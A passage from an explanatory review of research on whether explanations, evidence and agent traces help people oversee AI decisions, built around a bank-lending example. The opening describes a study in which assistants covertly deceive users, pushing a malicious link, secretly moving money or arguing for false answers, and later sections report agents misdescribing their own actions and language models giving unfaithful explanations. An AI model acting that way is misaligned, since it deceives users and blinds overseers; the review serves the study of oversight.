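- In **Web of Lies**, an assistant tries to convince the user of a false answer.

The researchers mixed records of assistants that had deceived someone with records of assistants that had not, and removed the secret instructions and the AI's private reasoning. The task is harder than most tests of error detection because a deceptive assistant can do its visible job well.

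Unaided people judged about 65% of the records correctly. This is a weak result, because about two thirds of the records involved deception, so calling every assistant suspicious would have scored about the same. GPT-5-mini judged about 73% correctly. In Hidden Agenda, people and the model could each catch things the other missed, because people tended to notice social manipulation, such as attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting technical threats.

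The question had only two answers, so showing the two most likely ones gave people a reason to think the assistant was suspicious and a reason to think it wasn't. The researchers tested this two-sided explanation on the records about which the model was least confident, 17 of which were in the main analysis. Correct judgements rose from 26 out of 51 without help to 35 out of 51 with it. The model alone was right about 14 of the 17.

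This result is encouraging but far too small to settle anything, and greater suspicion could explain it. In every deception case where the suggestions turned a wrong majority judgement into a right one, the assistant had been deceptive. The researchers think the AI's warning led people to look again at behaviour they would have dismissed. But a warning could have the same effect when the assistant was honest. To rule out greater suspicion as the explanation, we would need to know how often the two arguments led people to accuse honest assistants.

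It would also be hard to show the opposing argument only when it was needed. On these records, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right judgements from its wrong ones. A system that presented the case against its verdict only when its confidence was low would therefore be no more likely to present it when the verdict was wrong than when it was right.

Subtask delegation got all 17 deception cases wrong. In one, a tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about weeds, plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered them all confidently, so there was nothing left for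 a person to judge. The researchers suggest instructing the model to include questions about the assistant's conduct, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious parts highlighted.

Two-sided explanations could have the same problem, since arguments about whether Colin deserves a loan needn't mention his postcode. The officer would instead need arguments about whether the system followed the bank's policy. The case against would then have to identify something the policy doesn't allow, such as using postcodes.

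## Do people check better with evidence and records than with explanations?

An argument against a decision can be as hard to judge as an argument for it, so the officer reviewing Jane's refusal might prefer to see the material behind both. If the system gave her pension as a reason, her pension statement would show how much she receives. The statement is evidence, meaning material that exists independently of the AI's decision. The officer could also ask for a record, such as a log of the steps the software took. An explanation is an account of why the system decided as it did.

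Fok and Weld argue that people benefit from whatever lets them verify an answer. If they are right, evidence and records should often be more useful than explanations. In Si's fact-checking experiment, people did about as well with retrieved passages as with arguments on both sides. The studies below are all about wrong decisions.

### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output help people judge accuracy. They asked people recruited online whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled all 1,918 sentences.

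The AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, and picked out word-for-word quotes. It then explained what the quotes implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

In this experiment, people were checking Gemini's sentence and the fact-checker only advised them, so the researchers could hide the fact-checker's verdict while still showing the sentence. A bank could likewise show an officer the system's refusal and documents gathered by a second system, but hide the second system's opinion.

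The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues wanted to send these 280 sentences to people and leave the rest to the AI, so they looked for the kind of help that worked best for people checking those 280.

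They compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output:

- the search results, with or without the selected quotes
- the verdict, with or without the confidence score
- the quotes and reasoning, in various combinations with the verdict and the confidence score
- a debate, made up of one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

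The table compares three of these groups on the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. We can calculate d′ the same way as for Si's experiment.

| Shown with the sentence | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 |
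| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 |

Quotes without a verdict made people significantly more accurate when the fact-checker was right and didn't measurably reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the fact-checker was right, but lowered it sharply when the fact-checker was wrong. Of the nine kinds of help, only the search results with quotes significantly raised overall accuracy.

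In the other groups, search results without selected quotes made no measurable difference, although people spent longest on them. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from picking out the relevant passages. When the verdict was wrong, showing it with a confidence score but no reasoning made people significantly less accurate. A verdict alone also seemed to do some harm, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

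The debate didn't help people when the fact-checker was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Overall, people shown the debate were 64.9% accurate, slightly but not significantly below people with no help. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as the next longest form of help. They also hadn't trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides, so a better debate might have had more effect.

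The quotes did no harm, possibly because they were still accurate and relevant when the fact-checker reached the wrong verdict. People who saw only the quotes could then draw a better conclusion than the fact-checker did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence. An AI that selected only the quotes supporting a false claim could do much more damage.

### Practice, pay and sources

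The researchers also combined the AI's verdicts on the high-confidence sentences with people's majority votes on the other 280. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. The combined verdicts were right 89.3% of the time when people had no help and 91.3% when they saw quotes. But the group that saw quotes could include people from earlier rounds, so practice may account for some of the gain.

A later round, with about 470 people per group, suggests that practice matters a great deal. The raters had more experience of fact-checking by then, and those without help were right about 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier round. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with reasoning, verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Loan officers who check files every day are probably more like these practised raters than like beginners.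 They may gain little from evidence they could easily have found themselves, but a confident verdict could still mislead them.

Extra pay didn't solve the problem. Jain's team offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. With the bonus, accuracy among people with no help rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong. But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than those with no help. Money did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because people there could spot an error just by tracing the AI's route.

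*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations can weaken the benefit of evidence. People answered questions with help from a language model. When the model was wrong, they were right 31.8% of the time if they saw only its answer and sources, and 23.1% if they also saw an explanation. Without sources, they were right 21.8% of the time if they saw only the answer, and 17.2% if they also saw an explanation. Sources also helped people rely on the model when it was right. Even with sources and no explanation, people gave wrong answers more than two thirds of the time when the model was wrong.

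### Hearing the evidence or reading it

Evidence can also help when people can see the AI's answer. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to accept or reject an AI's answers to questions typed into Google. The AI took its answers from Wikipedia. The researchers chose the questions so that half the AI's answers were right and accepting all of them would score only 50%. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting an answer.

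There were seven groups of 75 people, and each person judged 40 answers. Some people heard the answers in a synthetic voice, like a voice assistant's, and others read them on a screen. Everyone who received evidence also learned the AI's confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article. The table shows how often people made the right decision.

| Given with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
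| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Confidence score | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Sentence containing the answer | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Summary written by the researchers | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Whole paragraph containing the answer | 70.4% | 77.6% |

When people listened, a single sentence worked best, and the whole paragraph was no longer significantly better than a confidence score. A paragraph took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, and listeners couldn't skim it or look back. The summary was as short as the single sentence but contained more information, and people did worse with it. The best length for evidence therefore depends on whether people read or hear it and how dense it is.

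The spoken sentence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. People accepted 34% of wrong answers with it, compared with 40% when they heard only a confidence score, and they also accepted more of the right answers. These rates imply that d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, rose from roughly 1.0 to 1.5. With the paragraph on screen, people accepted 30% of wrong answers and d′ was about 1.6. However, no group read only a confidence score on screen, so some of that improvement may come from reading instead of listening.

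These gains may also be larger than they would be in ordinary use, because González and colleagues removed questions where the AI's answer was right but the passage didn't support it. In practice, some right answers would come with irrelevant passages, and people who relied on the passages might reject those answers.

Even with the best evidence, people still accepted nearly a third of the wrong answers, usually for one of two reasons. Some passages made an answer sound plausible without confirming it. The AI named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and quoted a passage describing him as a Catholic priest and friar. Many people accepted the answer, although the passage had nothing to do with adoption. Other passages used the same words as the question. The AI answered that 30 teams play in baseball's National League, and many people accepted this even though its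 evidence gave 30 as the total for two leagues, with 15 in each.

A loan officer could make the same mistake with Jane's file by taking a genuine pension statement as support for refusing her loan, even if it doesn't show that her pension is too small to cover the repayments.

### What an agent's record contains

Checking is harder when an AI takes many steps, such as visiting several websites, applying filters and doing calculations, before it answers. The record of these steps, often called a trace, can be long, but it may contain the clue an overseer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, none of the AI agents involved acted on it.

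People often miss such clues too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, made six times, was to estimate the youth price when it couldn't find the real one. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

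A trace usually includes the agent's own description of what it did, which can be wrong. In the same study, one person believed from the log that the agent had added three items to a food order, but it had added only two. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that the most common agent error in an early study was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one visible in the screenshot. A written log may therefore be closer to an explanation than to evidence, whereas a screenshot lets the overseer check what happened.

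A log can still contain information that a sufficient reason leaves out. If the bank's software checked only Ruth's postcode before approving her loan, an accurate log would show this, whereas a sufficient reason might mention only her income and debt. An officer who read the log would have a good chance of discovering the rule, but might instead assume that the software was verifying Ruth's address.

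### Three ways to summarise a trace

People in the first study found the full traces long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three kinds of summary for the second:

- A **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A **citation** summary described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with links from the text to screenshots.
- A **specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick next to each one completed. It also listed assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes wouldn't bring guests.

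Twelve people used each kind of summary to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also open the full trace.

| | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification and worst with the flowchart, but this is weak evidence for either design. Each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. People also spent longer on those tasks.

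The flowchart may have performed badly because it can make a sensible plan look like a sensible result, even if the agent carried out one of the steps poorly. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Some found the specification confusing because it separated the requirements from the order of events. Participants opened the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary.

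For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

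| | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new display seems to have helped people find errors faster, but not find more of them. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display. But the intervals are wide, so a larger study could find quite different effects.

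The ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in the specification by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, it still got a green tick. A checklist for Ruth's loan might show accurate ticks for her income and her debt, and the officer might see no reason to read further.

Interactive evidence had similar effects in another small study. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found that only about three of the twelve steps in an average agent run were needed to check the answer. Their software picks out the web pages that mattered and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches still in place. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong city, the user can change the city and see the correct results.

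Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with this software and half with ordinary source links. Everyone could also read the list of steps the agent had taken. When people reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the software and 168 with the links. When the agent was wrong, they gave the correct answer 19 times out of 28 (67.9%) with the software and 17 times out of 28 (60.7%) with the links. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so the clear benefit was again speed. A bank could still use the time saved to review more decisions or examine each one more closely.

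### Checks that cannot reveal the error

Outside experiments, people often don't read the record. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at the same company. The developers rarely watched an agent's log or reasoning as it worked. When reviewing the finished code, they often assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts save time, but they fail if the agent departs from the plan or the tests don't cover the error.

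*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors get through. Thirty-six programmers each worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

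The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they left in place, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory automatic check, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They misread that evidence in five of these cases, recognised the defect in the other 30, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted testing. The largest group of failures came from general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

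One task shows why general checks failed. The code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. The programmer could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the total should then be zero.

An officer reviewing Ruth's approval would face a similar problem. Checking her income and debt against her bank statements would only confirm that both figures are correct. But if the officer resubmitted her application with a low income, the system would still approve it, which would show that it wasn't following the bank's rule. More evidence about Ruth wouldn't help unless the officer thought to run this test.

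A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In two of the six tasks, the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure. If the effect is real, an officer who catches one bad refusal may be less careful again after reading just one sound one.

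## Can an explanation expose a decision made for the wrong reason?

Most of the overseers described so far were looking for wrong outcomes. An officer reviewing Ruth's approval and Colin's refusal can object only to the reason behind them, the system's use of postcodes.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in systems that use unfair rules or accidental shortcuts, which are the closest tested cases to misalignment. These systems used information they shouldn't have, but none was pursuing a hidden aim.

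### A formal test for bias

Darwiche and Hirth treat some facts, such as gender, ethnicity or postcode, as protected, meaning that a decision shouldn't depend on them. They call a decision biased if changing only protected facts could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every minimal sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected fact.

The proof has two halves. If some sufficient reason contains no protected facts, changing the protected facts can't change the decision. If every sufficient reason contains a protected fact, all the unprotected facts together can't guarantee the decision, so some change to the protected facts must reverse it.

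The only sufficient reason for Colin's refusal is his low income together with his ordinary postcode. Postcode is a protected fact, so the refusal is biased. Ruth's approval has two sufficient reasons, {income, debt} and {postcode}. The first contains no protected fact, so she would have got the loan at any address, and her approval passes the test.

Ruth's approval is unbiased, but its explanation still shows that the system is biased. Darwiche and Hirth call a system biased if at least one of its decisions is, and prove that a single minimal sufficient reason containing a protected fact is enough to establish this. Ruth's {postcode} is such a reason. Because it is minimal, removing the postcode from it removes the guarantee of approval. There must therefore be applicants who are refused but would be approved if only their postcode changed, and Colin is one.

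An officer who sees one minimal sufficient reason can draw these conclusions:

| The reason shown | This decision | The system |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no protected fact | Not biased | May or may not be biased |
| Contains a protected fact | May or may not be biased | Biased |

An explanation that Ruth's high income and low debt were sufficient for approval shows the officer that her approval was unbiased, but not whether the system's rule is biased. Bias in a decision and bias in a rule are easy to confuse. The formal test for a biased decision covers only whether protected facts could have changed the result for this applicant. Ruth's approval is still misaligned, because it came from a rule the bank would reject.

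Changing one fact at a time can miss bias. Darwiche and Hirth imagine a college that admits people with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich home town. Bob has good grades and comes from a rich town, but he failed the exam. The college would still admit him if he were a woman, because of his home town, or if he came from a poorer town, because he is a man. Changing both facts would reverse the decision, but an auditor who resubmitted his application with one change at a time would wrongly conclude that the decision was unbiased.

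Software can apply the test without anyone having to read every sufficient reason. It takes the complete reason, which combines them all, and treats every unprotected condition in it as met. Ruth's complete reason is "a favoured postcode, or a high income and low debt". Once the income and debt conditions are treated as met, it is true whatever her postcode, so her approval is unbiased. Colin's is "a low income and an ordinary postcode". Treating the income condition as met leaves "an ordinary postcode", which a change of address could make false, so his refusal is biased.

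However, someone first has to put postcodes on the list of protected facts. A bank that hadn't thought to include them would get a clean result for every decision.

### When a harmless fact stands in for a protected one

Suppose the bank's list included ethnicity but not postcodes. Colin's refusal would then pass the test, even if hardly anyone from his ethnic group lived in a favoured postcode. A fact that stands in for a protected one is called a proxy.

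In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) extend the test to proxies by adding background knowledge, which consists of constraints that all real applicants satisfy. They take one constraint from a set of German credit records that contains no single women borrowing to buy a car. If we treat this as a general rule, any single applicant for a car loan must be a man.

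In Sonna and Grastien's example, a system classifies a man called Yahya as a good credit risk. The explanation lists five facts that guarantee this result, including that he is single and wants to buy a car. His gender isn't among them, so the decision passes the older test. But the only real applicants who share all five facts are men, so Sonna and Grastien count the explanation as biased. Under their definition, a system is biased if, for at least one person, every explanation either includes the protected fact or applies only to real people who share that fact.

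They also prove that wherever a proxy exists, one can build two systems that treat every real applicant identically, even though the older test finds only one of them biased. For example, one system might approve car loans for all single people, and another only for single men. If no single women ever apply, the two systems will always agree. Yet only the second depends on gender, and the older test detects this by considering how each system would treat a hypothetical single woman.

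The extended test also has gaps. A proxy has to determine the protected fact with certainty, at least in some context, so a postcode where 95% of people share an ethnicity might not count. The constraint about car loans may also hold only by chance in the records, in which case the next single woman to apply for one would refute it.

An explanation that covers only men can still be fair, because equally creditworthy women may qualify for other reasons. Sonna and Grastien therefore propose comparing people by "aptitude", the quality the decision should depend on. Somebody has to map the facts that show aptitude in one group to the facts that show it in another, and people who disagree about fairness would probably disagree about that mapping too. The paper illustrates the method with examples from the credit records but doesn't test whether it helps human reviewers.

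### Do people notice an unfair lending rule?

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested people on both a protected trait, gender, and a proxy for it, university. The 350 participants used an AI's predictions to help judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications came from a real lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each and trained the AI on data in which women repaid less often. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw only the university, and the AI counted women's colleges against the applicant.

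Participants judged ten applicants, five men and five women. The AI predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

When the AI used gender directly, the charts made people significantly more likely to recognise that it was unfair. When it used universities, the charts made no significant difference to this. In both cases, people who saw the charts followed the AI's bias more closely than people who saw only the predictions. They approved fewer women, so their decisions were less fair, even when the charts had made them more likely to recognise the bias.

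However, their estimated accuracy rose. The researchers had built the data so that 40% of women repaid on time, compared with 60% of men, so a biased prediction was more likely to be right. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the explanations worked.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that explanations help people rationalise the AI's decisions. Some participants adopted the AI's assessment of universities, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college". Participants who saw no charts relied more on their own ideas about which colleges were prestigious.

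After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the AI had favoured men. They also told some of the participants who saw applicants' universities which ones were women's colleges. Participants then judged ten more applicants. Among people without charts, learning about the bias alone had no significant effect. Learning about the colleges as well made people more likely to call the AI unfair, but didn't make their decisions fairer. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

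The warnings worked better when people also saw the charts. In the university groups, people who saw both charts and warnings approved significantly more women after the warning than before it. But this mostly undid the harm from the charts, since their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who saw neither. In every condition, people were still fairer on average than the AI alone.

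### Suspicious words and respectable words

An explanation can also change which decisions people reject without helping them find the wrong ones. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants read short biographies and judged whether each described a professor or a teacher. They saw recommendations from one of two AI models that gave the same answers, but one relied on gendered words and the other on words relevant to the job. Both made errors that followed stereotypes, such as mistaking a female professor for a teacher. The explanations highlighted the words that most influenced each recommendation, and a comparison group saw no explanations.

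Highlighting gendered words or job-related words did not make people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw gendered words highlighted thought the AI was less fair and overrode it more often. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* puts the difference in override rates between the two kinds of highlighting at 4.5 percentage points. The extra overrides tended to go against stereotypes whether or not the AI had been right, for example by changing a woman's label from teacher to professor. This narrowed the gap between the error rates for men and for women. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap, because people became more willing to accept recommendations that fitted the stereotypes.

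People's reaction to gendered words is partly encouraging for oversight, because they recognised a bad reason and acted on it. But they could act only by changing individual labels, which introduced an error whenever the model was right. An overseer who could escalate might instead have accepted the label and reported the model. People who saw job-related words had less reason to do either, although the recommendations were just as skewed. An officer who reads that Ruth was approved for her high income and low debt similarly has little reason to overrule the approval or report the model.

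### Clinicians and biased models

Experts might be better at recognising a bad reason in their own field. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Six of the cases came with AI predictions, three of them biased, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were given explanations and 231 were not.

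The researchers had trained some models to be biased on purpose. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis.

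The heat map for a model biased by age might highlight areas of low bone density. Because the heat map shows only locations, a clinician would have to recognise what the highlighted areas had in common, remember that bones become less dense with age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Showing clinicians a sentence such as "the model predicted pneumonia because the patient is over 80" would have been a fairer test of whether they can recognise a bad reason.

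The experiment also measured whether clinicians diagnosed patients correctly, not whether they noticed the model's bias. If a biased model predicted pneumonia in an 85-year-old who had it, a clinician who agreed would be marked correct even without noticing the bias. The results therefore show that biased models led clinicians to wrong diagnoses, but not how often clinicians would notice the bias when the model's diagnosis was correct.

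Heat maps may add little to a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of ordinary accuracy in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant.

### Looking for a flaw that nobody has named

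A reviewer who suspects a particular flaw can look for it, but misaligned systems may have flaws that no one has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this matters. They trained image models to rely on shortcuts, for example by adding a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who hadn't reached puberty. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added the tag to other X-rays and checked that the model changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

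In the part of the study with people, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. They saw either the model's predictions alone or one of three explanations:

- a heat map of the image
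- scores for how strongly the model responded to named concepts, such as a striped pattern
- the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
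| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that no explanation led unwarned people to reject the faulty model, but heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating from 4 to 3, while the sound model's stayed at 4. That drop could still help, because an undecided overseer may ask somebody else to look. The training images lowered both ratings, which suggests they made people more suspicious in general.

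Only people who were both warned and shown concept scores rated the faulty model below the midpoint. People who were warned but given no explanation rated it above the sound model. Someone has to choose the concepts in advance, so using concept scores is like asking directly whether the bank's system uses postcodes.

The researchers also tested the explanations without people. Heat maps and concept scores could reveal a visible shortcut, such as a tag, if the examples or concepts included it. They were much less reliable at revealing a blurred background, which is harder to see. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that ignored it, so an officer who used a similar tool might wrongly conclude that a system was flawed.

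*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. But it evaluates the explanation methods rather than the people using them, and people can miss a clue that an explanation contains. Most of Olson's participants did spot the faulty Space Invaders player, but they knew in advance that there was one.

### A language model in place of the auditor

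Guo and colleagues simulated an audit of how a model had been trained. They trained one text generator on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. In each test, they chose one of the two at random and gave it some text to continue. A language model, Qwen3-14B, read the original text and the continuation, then judged whether the generator was toxic.

In some conditions, Qwen also saw descriptions of the generator's one to five most important internal features. The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to a recognisable pattern. Qwen had written the descriptions itself from texts that strongly activated each feature. The table shows how much the descriptions improved Qwen's accuracy.

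| Features shown | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| 2 | 0 (−1 to 7) |
| 3 | 2 (1 to 3) |
| 4 | 3 (2 to 4) |
| 5 | 4 (3 to 5) |

The researchers also calculated that an ideal reader given only the top three features would get about 96% of the possible improvement over guessing, and that further features would add almost nothing. Qwen gained just two points from three features and kept improving with the fourth and fifth, perhaps because the extra features repeated something it had overlooked. Real readers may therefore need longer explanations than an ideal reader would.

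A simulated reader is useful for this kind of comparison because it can easily judge enough cases to make small differences measurable. It could help researchers discard unpromising explanations before recruiting people. But it can't show how people would react to those explanations. Qwen's four-point gain gives no evidence about whether a human auditor would skip the fifth description, or trust the system more because its explanation looked technical.

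The set-up also complicates the results, because Qwen may have interpreted its own descriptions more accurately than a person would. In addition, the prompts that included the features described Qwen as a security analyst, while the prompts without them did not. This difference may have affected the size of the gains, although it can't explain why five features helped more than one. Qwen was also looking specifically for toxicity, so the audit did not test whether it could find an unexpected flaw.

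### One decision or a pattern over many

Qwen judged one piece of text at a time, and Goyal's participants judged one applicant at a time. A bias may be invisible in a single case. Even an AI that approves three out of five men and two out of five women could easily be fair. A reviewer would need to see the outcomes for about 97 men and 97 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between approval rates of 60% and 40%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance.

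An explanation can reveal in one case a bias that would otherwise take hundreds of cases to find. The AI in that experiment counted being female against every woman by the same amount, so a single chart showed the bias. The charts with universities showed only that a particular college had counted against a particular applicant. To find the bias, someone would have had to compare several charts and know which colleges were for women. Goyal and colleagues note that judging applicants one at a time also made the bias harder to correct, because people couldn't compare the women and decide whose prediction to change.

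None of these experiments compared people who saw single decisions with people who saw the same decisions side by side. We can use the lending rule to estimate what an officer could learn from each. As before, we assume that half of applicants have a high income, half have low debt and 1% live in a favoured postcode.

The system would approve about 258 of 1,000 applicants and refuse the rest. The formal test would count 750 of these decisions as biased, including every refusal, since a favoured postcode would have reversed it. Yet the bank's own rule would have given the same outcome in 99% of those 750. The only visible mistakes would be seven or eight approvals of people with a low income or high debt. An officer who read 100 approvals chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these, and would find about three on average. The officer could take one for a slip,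 but three from the same few postcodes would suggest that the system favours those postcodes.

Reading refusals would never reveal this kind of mistake, because the bank's rule would have refused those applicants too. Explanations would help, because every strict sufficient reason for a refusal includes the applicant's ordinary postcode. An officer who counted how often each fact appeared would see the postcode every time. But if the reasons only had to hold 95% of the time, the postcode would disappear from every refusal, as it did for Colin, and could appear only in the reasons for approving the ten or so applicants who live in favoured postcodes.

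## What if the explanation is untrue?

Every strict sufficient reason for refusing Colin includes his ordinary postcode, but an officer can rely on this only if software works out the reason from the lending system itself. If a language model refused Colin and then wrote its own explanation, it could cite only his low income, and nothing in his file would contradict it.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision, whether or not it is right about the case. "High income and low debt" describes Ruth accurately, but it is unfaithful if the software approved her after checking only her postcode. If a system misread Jane's pension as too low and refused her because of it, "her pension is too low" would be a faithful explanation even though it is false.

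Most of the experiments with people described below used explanations that were wrong about the subject, not ones known to misrepresent how the AI reached its decision. None tested whether people notice a misaligned decision. The research on language models' written reasoning comes closer to misalignment, but it measures the models, not their overseers.

### Why faithfulness matters most for misaligned decisions

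A wrong decision often conflicts with evidence outside the explanation. Jane's pension statement would show the misread digit whatever reason the system gave. But when the system approves Ruth, every fact in her file is correct and the bank would have approved her too. The only error is in the rule the system used, so a false account of that rule hides the error from the officer.

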